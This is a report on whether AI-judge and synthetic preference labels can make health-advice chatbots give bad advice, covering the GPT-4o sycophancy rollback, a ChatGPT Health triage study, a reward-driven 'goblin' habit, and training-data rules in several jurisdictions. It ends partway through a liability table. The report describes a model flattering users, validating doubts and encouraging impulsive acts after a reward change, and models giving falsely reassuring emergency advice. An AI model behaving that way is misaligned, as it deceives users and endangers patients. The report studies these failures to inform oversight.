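On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after changing the reward signals used to train it. Within two days, the new version was clearly too agreeable. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

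The update's automated behaviour tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests included questions about suicide and health, but the launch process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let such problems block a launch even when the metrics look good.

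The added ratings came from people, not AI, but the failure still involved an oversight gap because most users can't judge whether a medical answer is right. Someone who is told that a worrying symptom is harmless may press thumbs-up before finding out whether that's true. AI judges can also favour agreement with the user, so replacing users' ratings with machine labels wouldn't necessarily remove the problem.

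The case is good evidence that an added reward can worsen a model's behaviour while the usual measures improve. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is, because OpenAI gives no figures for how much each reward counted and outsiders can't repeat the training to find out. The account also doesn't describe a patient who came to harm.

### The ChatGPT Health triage test

Unlike the rollback, the 2026 test of ChatGPT Health measured a failure in health advice, but the cause of that failure is unknown. ChatGPT Health lets users connect their medical records to ChatGPT and ask questions about them. OpenAI launched it on January 7, 2026, and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well it judged urgency.

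*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 scenarios, each written once with only symptoms and history and once with added findings such as blood tests. The team also varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care, which produced 960 responses in total. Each prompt required one of four answers, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct answers in advance and agreed closely.

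In cases with only one correct answer, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the physicians had in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. In all 33, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses to nonurgent cases, mostly by suggesting a routine appointment.

News reports focused on the undertriage rate for emergencies, about 52%. The 64 responses behind that figure all came from four vignettes about two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The table shows how often ChatGPT Health undertriaged each condition, and the results for six other models that a second team tested with the same form of prompt.

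| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health | Six other models |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 |

The asthma patient, a 36-year-old man, had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. ChatGPT Health correctly described his raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough, but then gave his ability to speak in full sentences as one reason he could wait. In an additional test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, none of its 128 responses undertriaged the case. It seems to be weaker in emergencies that depend on how a condition is developing.

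The team also found that a banner with a crisis helpline appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For a man who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt omitted his normal test results and in none when the prompt included them. The banner is part of the platform, so this fault may lie in the software around the model rather than in preference training.

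OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design was "a misleading reflection" of ChatGPT Health's "performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), the company also said that it had built the product for conversations with follow-up questions, that only a limited number of people had access, and that it was still improving safety before a wider release.

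The second team's results support part of that reply. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the original vignettes through six other models, twice each. They could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. With the original prompts, the six models undertriaged the emergencies in 17% of responses. The figure rose to 50% when the same cases were written in a patient's words and the models could answer freely. It fell to 21% when the models had to answer the same patient wording with one letter.

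The free-text answers were often better than the 50% figure suggests. For ketoacidosis, a typical answer told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. AI judges had to reduce this to one of four levels, and often chose "within 24 to 48 hours". An AI judge that labels preference pairs has a similar problem because it must also reduce conditional advice to a single label.

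The physicians' reference standard is also open to dispute. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers did not think the asthma cases had to go straight to the emergency department. Of the 33 undertriaged responses, 28 concerned asthma, so the headline rate depends heavily on that judgment. The comparison in the table is imperfect too, because the other models saw only the basic form of each vignette. ChatGPT Health undertriaged only one of those four prompts.

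Newer models appear to do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of respiratory questions, found that ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses. Gemini 3.5 Flash undertriaged 8 and Grok 4.1 undertriaged 11. Its questions and scoring differed from those used for ChatGPT Health, so it isn't a retest of that product. OpenAI also reports that the share of ChatGPT's health responses with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months.

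ChatGPT Health did give poor advice in at least some of these cases, especially for ketoacidosis, which the physician reviewer did not dispute. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained too few very mild and very serious cases, but they had no access to the data. A judge that preferred moderate advice could produce the same pattern, as could the smaller model behind the product at the time, its standing instructions, or the demand for a single answer.

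OpenAI could narrow down the cause by running the four vignettes on copies of the model saved before and after each stage of training. If the advice became less urgent only after preference training, the labels or rewards would be the first things to check. Outsiders can't run this test, and they can't assume the labels were synthetic, because more than 260 physicians give feedback that informs ChatGPT's health answers.

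### A habit that OpenAI traced to its source

OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, a harmless habit that *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces to a particular reward. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

The first clue came from comparing groups of users. At the time, ChatGPT offered a playful personality called Nerdy, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. OpenAI then compared answers the model wrote during training, with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

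The habit had also spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI found many examples of it in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, some of which came from earlier models' answers. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company had to add an instruction to limit the habit in its coding tool.

Finding the cause took months, even though the company had its own training outputs, reward scores and usage data. The symptom was also unusually easy to search for, because "goblin" is a rare word that a program can count. Counting words won't find unwarranted reassurance. "This is usually nothing to worry about" is good advice for most colds but terrible for some chest pain, so a clinician would have to read the answers to tell the difference.

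### Why a traced case is unlikely

None of these accounts or the research described earlier traces harm to a patient back to a synthetic preference label. Such a case may exist, but proving it would require records that developers seldom publish and may not keep.

Suppose the woman with nausea and jaw pain takes an antacid on a model's advice and has a heart attack at home. An investigator would need her conversation, the exact version of the model, the preference pairs used to train that version, and the judge's name and instructions. If training used a reward model, they would also need the scores it gave during training. They would then have to show that the labels changed the advice, probably by correcting the labels, retraining the model and comparing the answers.

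Even with complete records, an investigator might be able to estimate only the probability that the labels caused the answer this woman received. In the earlier calculation, training raised the share of users who received the reassuring answer from about 5% to about 17%, so roughly 5 in every 17 users who received it after training would have received it anyway.

Published research suggests that records of synthetic data are patchy. *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 biomedical studies that used synthetic data, and only 30 described the data as fully or partly accessible. These studies were peer-reviewed, and their authors had more reason to share data than a company with a commercial product does. Lawsuits like the one CBS News reported in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI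 claims* may eventually bring private records to light.

The lack of a traced case is therefore only weakly reassuring, especially about faults that affect only one uncommon presentation, because each bad answer would look like an isolated mistake.

### How directly each case bears on synthetic labels

None of the cases is direct evidence, which would trace bad health advice in a deployed model to wrong labels from an AI judge. Partial evidence shows one part of that path, either that a reward made a deployed model worse or that a health advice model gave bad advice. Analogous evidence comes from a different kind of training that failed in a similar way.

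| Case | Source of the data or labels | What investigators established | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson for Oncology | Invented patients, with treatments chosen by one or two doctors per cancer | Unsafe recommendations, which IBM's own slides largely blamed on the training | Analogous |
| Model collapse in medical text | Documents written by earlier models, with no clinical review | Repeated imitation removed rare findings and increased false reassurance | Analogous |
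| GPT-4o rollback | Users' ratings, added to other rewards | A change in rewards probably made a deployed model more sycophantic | Partial |
| ChatGPT Health triage test | Undisclosed | Some emergency advice was not urgent enough, for unknown reasons | Partial |
| Goblin metaphors | A reward for a playful style, from an unspecified source | One reward produced a harmless habit that spread beyond its intended setting | Partial |

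## What regulators ask about the origin of training data

Investigators can trace bad advice to a training label only if the developer kept records, and regulators are among the few outsiders who can require them. How much a regulator learns depends on whether its rules cover health advice models, whether developers must disclose synthetic data, whether the labeler must have medical expertise, and whether a person must check the labels.

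For a chatbot that the public asks about symptoms, none of the rules described here produces a yes to all four questions. The regulators that ask most about labels oversee medical devices, and most of the popular chatbots are not sold as devices. The rules that do cover those chatbots mainly concern where the training data came from, and seldom whether the medical judgments in it are right.

### Which models count as devices in the United States

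The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, AI counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. The FDA applies this test to each function of a product. A program that transcribes a doctor's notes would probably not be regulated as a device, but a feature of the same program that suggested a diagnosis could be.

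In January 2026 the FDA updated two guidance documents that largely determine which products fall outside its oversight. One, on general wellness, covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. This includes a model that suggests a bedtime routine, but not one that tells a parent whether a feverish seven-week-old needs a doctor, because the parent is asking about a possible illness.

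The other document concerns software that supports clinical decisions. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA considers whether the software supports a health professional's judgment or replaces it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Software that supports the professional's judgment, allows this review and meets some other conditions isn't a device. But Congress wrote this exclusion for software that advises professionals, so a model that advises patients or parents can't rely on it.

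The FDA may not treat every such model as a device or act against it. An older FDA policy on software functions, last revised in 2022, lists products that may be devices but that the agency doesn't intend to regulate actively. They include programs that use a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. The FDA had fixed questionnaires in mind, and it is unclear whether the policy also covers a chatbot that does the same thing in conversation. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a new draft of this policy among the device center's priorities.

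A company can also say that its product isn't for medical use, as OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT Health. This helps its case, but the FDA can also consider the product's design and promotion when it decides what use the maker intends. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises companies that have concluded their tools fall outside FDA jurisdiction to reconsider, especially for patient-facing products they describe as educational. Law firms have an interest in recommending legal reviews, but it is in fact uncertain whether such products fall outside FDA jurisdiction.

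The FDA has cleared at least one product that uses a language model. It cleared UpDoc on December 23, 2025, for a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. In such a product, preference training may affect how the model talks to the patient, but the protocol determines the medical decision. The clearance is therefore weak evidence of how the FDA would treat a model whose medical advice comes from its training.

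### What the FDA's draft guidance asks about labels

For products that are medical devices, the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 7, 2025) contains the most detailed US questions about training data. It recommends what a company should include when it applies to sell an AI-enabled device. The FDA reasons that the model is part of how the device works, so reviewers need to understand the data that shaped it.

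The FDA defines synthetic data as data created artificially, for example by simulation, usually to resemble real patient data without describing any real person. It asks developers to explain fully how they generated such data and why the data suit the purpose. A machine-written question from an imaginary patient fits this definition well, but a preference label fits less well because it isn't meant to resemble anything in a patient's record. The FDA also asks separate questions about annotations, which include preference labels.

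The table applies the main recommendations to fully synthetic preference data. The right-hand column shows what a developer would probably have to write.

| What the FDA recommends describing | What this means for a fully synthetic set |
|---|---|
| How the developer generated synthetic data, and why they are suitable | The models and prompts that wrote the questions and answers |
| Rules for including and excluding data | Any filter, such as a model's difficulty score |
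| The expertise of the annotators | The AI judge, and any evidence that it can judge medical answers |
| Instructions to the annotators | The judge's prompt and rubric |
| Checks on the annotations, and how disagreements were settled | Spot checks, repeated runs or a second judge, if there were any |
| The plan for incorrect annotations | Whether the developer corrects, deletes or ignores them |
| The data behind any pre-trained model | Often unknown if another company made the model |

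Honest answers would expose most of the oversight gap. They would show a reviewer that a model chose the questions and labelled the pairs, and that no clinician read them. The row on exclusions would also show a danger in ProMedical's difficulty filter, where a model could drop a simple but vital question about fever.

The FDA also asks how the developer established the reference standard and how uncertain that standard is. If clinicians set it, the FDA asks for their number and qualifications, the grading protocol, whether they worked blind, and how much they disagreed. These detailed questions apply only to clinicians. A developer who used an AI judge would still have to explain how it set the standard, but in this part of the draft the FDA does not ask how often the judge errs on medical questions or changes its answer from run to run.

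Some of the advice on annotation is also less useful when the annotator is a model. The FDA recommends that each annotator work without knowing what the others decided. This lets two physicians catch each other's mistakes, but repeated runs of one AI judge make mostly the same mistakes.

The FDA warns that data from abroad may bias a model because medical practice differs between countries, and it asks for the names of the clinical sites that supplied the data. A synthetic dataset has no clinical sites, so the developer could truthfully leave that part blank even if the judge model had applied another country's fever threshold to every pair.

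The FDA draft's definition of bias still describes systematic label error well. It defines AI bias as a tendency to be wrong in a consistent way because of limits in the training data or mistaken assumptions. One of its examples is a set of skin photographs in which a ruler appears beside the melanomas. A model trained on them may learn to look for the ruler, much as a health advice model may learn brevity instead of urgency.

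The FDA doesn't set a minimum level of expertise for annotators or a maximum error rate, and it doesn't require a person to check any labels. It mentions consensus and sampling as ways to assess annotation quality, and leaves the choice to the developer. The word "should" in FDA guidance means a recommendation, not a requirement.

The guidance also seems to still be a draft after almost two years. The FDA's plan for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on September 30, put the final version on the B-list, its second tier of priorities. Companies can treat the draft as a sign of what reviewers may ask, but it isn't settled policy.

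### The discussion paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. On the paper's web page, the agency explains that it isn't proposing policy changes or telling companies what evidence to submit. It also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do everything the paper discusses.

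Formal rules could be a long way off. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) compares the new discussion paper to the FDA's earlier work on AI, which began with a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021 but led to important guidance only some years later. Covington also points out that the new paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions are devices.

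The FDA suggests judging the risk of a function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low, while advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency department would rank high, even though the software only provides information. The agency is also considering whether advice to patients carries more risk than the same advice to professionals, because patients are less able to notice a mistake.

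Several of the FDA's points match known weaknesses of AI judges and the models they train. The agency notes that a conversation can start with general information and gradually turn into instructions, so testers need to follow it over several turns. It counts both missed emergencies and needless referrals as harmful. It also says that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make advice less directive. An AI judge could easily reward that phrase as a sign of caution, even in an answer that tells someone with jaw pain to take an antacid first.

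#### Testing the finished device

The FDA would evaluate the device as patients use it, including its instructions, search tools and safeguards, rather than the underlying model alone. The agency compares the process to how doctors qualify, with standard tests followed by a check in realistic practice. The tests could cover ten areas, including whether the device recognises emergencies, avoids false reassurance, expresses uncertainty and calculates doses correctly. The practical check could range from replaying old patient questions to a randomised trial.

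This approach makes sense because two products built on the same training data can behave differently if their instructions differ. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA wants standard benchmarks because it thinks generative AI may accept more possible inputs than anyone can test.

The size of that range is also a reason to ask about training data. Testers can't try every way of describing a heart attack, but if they knew that one AI judge had labelled all the pairs about atypical symptoms, they could test more descriptions of those symptoms. Provenance can't replace testing, and the FDA's emphasis on the finished device could lead reviewers to give these questions less attention unless they use the answers to choose test cases.

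Synthetic data can also weaken the tests. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, the FDA accepts that invented cases and virtual patients could support automated testing, but asks how companies should allow for differences between synthetic and real data. Suppose one model writes both the training and test questions, and always describes a heart attack as crushing chest pain. The health advice model then won't be trained on heart attacks that cause jaw pain, and the test won't reveal the omission.

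#### Independent judges, including AI judges

The FDA expects the experts who score a device's test answers to be independent of both the device's seller and the model's developer. Innolitics quotes the paper as adding that this "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM" (large language model), so the FDA is at least open to AI judges in testing.

In effect, a company could not use its own model to grade its device. If OpenAI sought approval for a health product, GPT-4.1, which grades HealthBench, would not seem to qualify as the judge. The restriction is sensible, given the evidence that models may give higher grades to answers in a familiar style.

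But a model from another company can still share the device's blind spots. According to FDA's summary of an earlier advisory committee meeting, an agency scientist said that evaluation by models needs careful oversight to avoid leakage between models. The scientist also described expert evaluation as costly and subjective. Innolitics recommends checking an AI judge against a subsample that people have scored, which would show at least some of the shared errors.

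The independence requirement covers only testing. A developer could train a model on labels from its own AI judge, with no clinician involved, and then hire an independent panel to score the result. Nothing in the published accounts of the paper suggests that the FDA would object.

#### Clinicians who review real conversations

The FDA also asks how to monitor devices after they go on sale. One option is for qualified, independent clinicians to regularly review samples of real questions and answers against preset criteria. Other options are to repeat the original tests and to watch for declining performance. The agency asks whether supervisory AI systems could do some of this work, and how to evaluate those systems.

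Regular clinician review would be a considerable improvement for consumer chatbots, whose makers now decide for themselves how much review to do. It would still leave the oversight gap in training, because clinicians would read the model's answers and not the preference labels used to train it.

The FDA is considering whether stronger monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version on one population, that monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted, and that the cost of early studies can bankrupt small companies. Innolitics sells services to those companies, but its argument is reasonable for errors that are common and easy to spot.

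The case for monitoring is weaker for errors on rare presentations. A small monthly sample of conversations may contain no one with jaw pain and nausea, and the patients who receive bad advice in the meantime bear the risk. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, also doubts that the FDA will accept later monitoring in place of some earlier evidence. The agency has said that later data could fill gaps in the evidence for a device, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to act on this. Lenz adds that the proposed monitoring may need new legal powers.

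### A confidential file on foundation models

A device maker often can't answer the FDA's questions about training data because another company trained the model. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers adapt for particular tasks. FDA slides on generative AI list foundation models whose provenance the device maker doesn't control as a challenge for regulators. A small company that builds a symptom checker on someone else's model may know everything about its own 5,000 preference pairs but nothing about the millions of labels used earlier to train that model.

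The discussion paper proposes a Foundation Model Device Master File as a remedy. The model's developer would send information about the model to the FDA, which would keep it confidential. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file in its application, and FDA reviewers could read the file without showing it to the device maker. The FDA already runs a master file program for other device information.

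According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the file could cover:

- the model's architecture and the provenance of its training data
- its known limitations, ways it tends to fail and health-related test results, including results for subgroups of patients
- its safeguards, the developer's commitments on updates and the availability of audit logs

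The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

"Provenance" could call for a lot of detail here or very little. A developer might write that it used a mixture of human and AI-generated preference data, which would be true of most large models and of little use to a reviewer. A useful entry would state how many of the preference pairs concerned health, which model labelled them, what instructions that model had, and how many of the pairs a clinician had read. The FDA could ask for this detail in a template, and a developer with good records could provide it easily.

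Participation would be voluntary, and the FDA recognises that model developers have limited incentive to disclose. Innolitics thinks some would take part to attract customers who make medical devices. That may work for companies that want such customers, but a company whose main health product is its own chatbot would not have this reason to file if the chatbot isn't a device.

Regulators probably have to offer confidentiality to get any detail at all, but this limits who can use the information. Outside researchers couldn't compare a file with the model's observed mistakes. A device maker couldn't use it to decide which topics to test unless the developer shared the same facts by contract.

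### Opposing comments on the paper

The FDA took comments until October 19, 2026. It received more than 500, and their advice differed widely, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *GenAI*.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports judging both independence and consequences but objects to several possible uses of this approach. It wants the FDA to decide first whether a function is legally a device, and not to let the function's position on the risk chart determine the route to approval. It also asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise place similar products in different categories.

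The Chamber's most relevant objection is that the FDA shouldn't presume a tool to be riskier simply because a patient uses it. It points out that a tool that collects information for the next doctor's visit is very different from one that recommends changing a dose today. The Chamber would look at how the output leads to action, including whether a qualified person reviews the advice first.

This distinction between the two tools is fair, but it doesn't help the ordinary health chatbot much. When a parent asks about a feverish baby at night and follows the answer, no qualified person checks the advice first. By the Chamber's test, that use is high-risk, and so would be many of the questions people ask when deciding whether to see a doctor.

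Provider groups were more concerned about who should do the checking. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best placed to evaluate their tools. Only the developer knows how it labelled the training data, which supports that view. Courts decide legal responsibility for harm separately, under other rules.

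After an FDA committee discussed generative AI in November 2024, the device industry's lobby group AdvaMed said the agency already had sufficient powers, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its approval routes (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

### The European Union

EU law has one set of duties on the origin of training data for high-risk AI systems and another for general-purpose models. Only the high-risk duties deal with labelling, and they won't apply to medical devices before August 2028.

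Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage their data in a way that suits the system's purpose. This includes the origin of the data and preparation steps such as annotation and labelling. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could affect health and safety. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete.

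A separate annex lists what the developer must record in a technical file, including, where relevant, the origin of the training data, how the developer obtained and selected them, and the labelling procedures. To describe fully synthetic preference data accurately, the developer would therefore have to mention the AI judge. However, Article 10 doesn't require medically qualified labellers or specify who decides whether a label is an error. As adopted in 2024, it mentions synthetic data only as an alternative to using sensitive personal data when a developer checks for bias.

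The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems while they are in use, but this duty does not require anyone to read the training labels. A doctor who can overrule a model's advice may satisfy the duty.

A medical device is high-risk under the Act only if it contains or consists of AI in a safety-relevant role and device law requires an outside body to assess it. In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national authorities, and the EU's AI Board explained how the two laws overlap in non-binding guidance, MDCG 2025-6. Under it, a manufacturer can combine the documents for both laws in one technical file, so the questions about data would become part of an assessment the manufacturer already has to pass.

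Under EU device law, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs such an outside assessment. But as in the United States, whether the law applies depends first on the maker's intended purpose. A general chatbot whose maker doesn't present it as a medical product usually isn't covered, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028. The duties for other high-risk uses listed in the Act start on December 2, 2027. Those uses include triaging emergency patients, but it isn't clear whether this covers a chatbot that tells people at home to go to hospital. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most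 of these duties don't apply directly, so Article 10 may never bind device makers in its present form.

General chatbots come under the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models. Developers of these models must publish a summary of the content they used for training, and the Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, while older models have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The template covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, so it includes preference data.

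The template's section on synthetic data requires the developer to say whether it used AI-generated data and to identify the models that produced the data, at least when those models are on the market. This is the clearest public disclosure of synthetic data that any of these regimes requires from large developers. But the disclosure covers the model as a whole, so a developer can report that it used its own earlier models to generate alignment data without revealing that some of the data concerned heart attacks, or that no clinician had checked the data.

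Smaller health companies will often not have to publish a summary of their training data. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that adapts another developer's model generally becomes a provider of a general-purpose model only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a large model, preference training on 100,000 medical pairs would take far less than that. The training step most likely to shape the model's medical advice could then be missing from any public summary.

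### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) makes a similar distinction between general and medical products. In a 2023 statement on language models, it wrote that a model developed or adapted for specifically medical purposes is likely to be a medical device, and that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be one if its developer doesn't claim it is suitable for medical use.

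UK device law has no specific duty to disclose synthetic training data and no rule on who may label preference pairs. Manufacturers must show that a device is safe and performs as they claim, and an assessor could ask about the training data when checking this. For many lower-risk software products, however, the manufacturer itself declares that the product complies, and no outside assessor sees the evidence.

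In 2021, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published principles on machine learning in medical devices. One principle is that developers should use the best available methods to establish a reference standard. A panel of physicians would normally meet this principle for a question such as infant fever. The principles don't address whether a strong AI judge would also meet it, which is debatable because current models can match physicians on many tests.

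In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare, and it has been testing some products with their developers in a program called the AI Airlock. It can use both to ask about training labels before any new rules require developers to answer such questions.

### California

California's training-data law, AB 2013, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to developers who make generative AI available to Californians and covers systems released since the start of 2022. It has a few exceptions, such as for national security, but none for health, so a symptom chatbot that falls outside medical device law still has to comply.

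The developer must publish a high-level summary of its training data, including the sources, the approximate number of data points, any cleaning or processing, and the dates when it first used the data. Fine-tuning counts as training. If the data has labels, the summary must describe the types of label. "Preference labels that compare two answers" would probably be enough, so a reader could not learn from that description who or what compared the answers.

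The developer must also state whether it used synthetic data generation, and may choose to explain why it needed the synthetic data. The legal definition describes a process that uses seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. That fits a method like HuatuoGPT's, in which ChatGPT expanded a set of handwritten instructions. The definition less clearly covers an AI judge that labels existing answers, because the judge produces a verdict rather than a new example. A developer with human-written answers and machine-made labels could perhaps answer no to the synthetic data question in good faith.

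Even a full answer to whether a system was trained on synthetic data would be a single yes for the whole system. Nearly every large developer now uses some synthetic data, so a yes doesn't show whether physicians provided all of a model's health labels or saw none of them.

### China

China's rules come closest to requiring that people check labels. They apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, so they cover a general chatbot that answers health questions, regardless of its intended purpose.

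China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to write clear labelling rules, train their labellers, assess the quality of the labels and check a sample for accuracy. A technical document of February 2024, TC260-003, set numerical requirements for these duties. National standards followed, including GB/T 45654-2025 on basic security requirements and GB/T 45674-2025 on data annotation, both in force since November 1, 2025.

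The 2024 document sets two tests for training data:

- People must inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from all the training data, and at least 96% must pass.
- Software such as keyword filters and classifiers must inspect at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of those items must pass.

An item passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Most concern matters such as banned political content, discrimination and privacy, but the list also covers services with higher safety needs, such as medical information. For those services, content counts as a risk if it seriously contradicts scientific knowledge, or if it contains no serious error but is too unreliable to help the user.

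These figures offer little protection against errors on one medical topic. The sample comes from all the training data, which include a huge amount of ordinary text, so it may contain hardly any preference pairs. Even if a provider drew all 4,000 items from the 100,000 pairs in the heart-attack example, it would expect to find about 16 of the 400 wrong labels, well below the 160 failures that the 96% threshold allows.

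An inspector checking the content for unsafe text might not notice those 16 mislabeled pairs, because a wrong label doesn't change the text of either answer.

The document's separate rules on annotation are more relevant to the problem. They distinguish safety annotation, which trains a model to avoid the listed risks, from functional annotation, which trains it to do a task. At least one reviewer must approve every safety annotation. For functional annotation, people must check a sample from each batch, and if they find inaccurate labels, the provider must have the batch relabelled.

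The category therefore determines how many pairs a reviewer must check. If a provider treated the choice between an ambulance and an antacid as safety annotation, a reviewer would have to look at all 500 pairs. If the provider treated it as a functional label about helpful medical advice, the reviewer would only need to look at a sample, whose size the document doesn't specify. The functional reading seems more natural for most health preference pairs. A careful provider could classify emergency topics as safety and the rest as functional.

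The rules also require providers to train and test their annotators, and bar anyone from both labelling and reviewing on the same task. People qualify by passing the provider's own test, so a reviewer without medical training could approve every label in the heart-attack set without breaking the rules. The rules are written for human annotators, so it is unclear how a provider should apply them when an AI judge does the labelling.

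Regulators ask stricter questions about products that are medical devices. In its 2022 review guidelines for AI devices, China's device regulator asks how a company selected, trained and assessed its annotators, with seniority and work experience among the possible criteria, and how it settled disagreements. The guidelines resemble the FDA's draft and, like it, don't cover chatbots that aren't devices.

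### How the rules compare

The table is current as of early December 2026. "Labellers" includes AI judges, and the last column covers checks on training labels, not on the finished model's answers.

| Rules | Cover health advice models? | Must developers disclose synthetic data? | Must labellers have medical expertise? | Must a person check the labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | Only functions that count as devices | Recommended, to the FDA | No minimum, but the FDA recommends describing their expertise | No, but the FDA recommends describing any checks |
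| FDA discussion paper, 2026 | Only functions that count as devices | No; a voluntary, confidential file could include provenance | No; the paper's expectations concern those who score tests | No; clinicians might sample answers after launch |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Mainly devices that need outside assessment, from August 2028 | Data origin goes in the technical file, which isn't public | No, but the file describes labelling procedures | No |
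| EU training-data summary | General-purpose models, but seldom smaller adaptations of them | Yes, publicly and in outline | No | No |
| UK device rules | Models with a medical purpose | No specific duty | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| California AB 2013 | Yes, if available to the public | Yes, publicly, but only whether the developer used it | No | No |
| China's generative AI rules | Yes, if offered to the public | No separate public disclosure | No; providers train and test their own annotators | Yes, by sample, or every item for safety annotation |

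## Who answers for harm

The rules on training data do not provide compensation for people who are harmed. Compensation depends on liability law, and courts have so far rarely had to consider who labelled a model's training data. A hypothetical case shows what they would have to decide.

A 52-year-old man writes to a symptom app at 11 p.m. Since dinner he has had a dull pressure under his breastbone, nausea and an aching jaw. The app replies that indigestion is the most likely cause and that he can wait until morning to see his doctor. At 4 a.m. he has a heart attack that permanently weakens his heart.

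The app's model learned from the 100,000 pairs described earlier, in which an AI judge rated the reassuring answer higher in 400 of 500 pairs about atypical heart-attack symptoms. A large AI company made the judge, a research group published the pairs, and a start-up used them to tune an open model. Another company offers that model as an app, which the man's clinic recommended.

| Party | What it probably knew | What it could have checked | What its terms usually disclaim |
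|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the judge | Its model makes mistakes on medical questions | How well the model's labels match clinicians' | Accuracy of any output |
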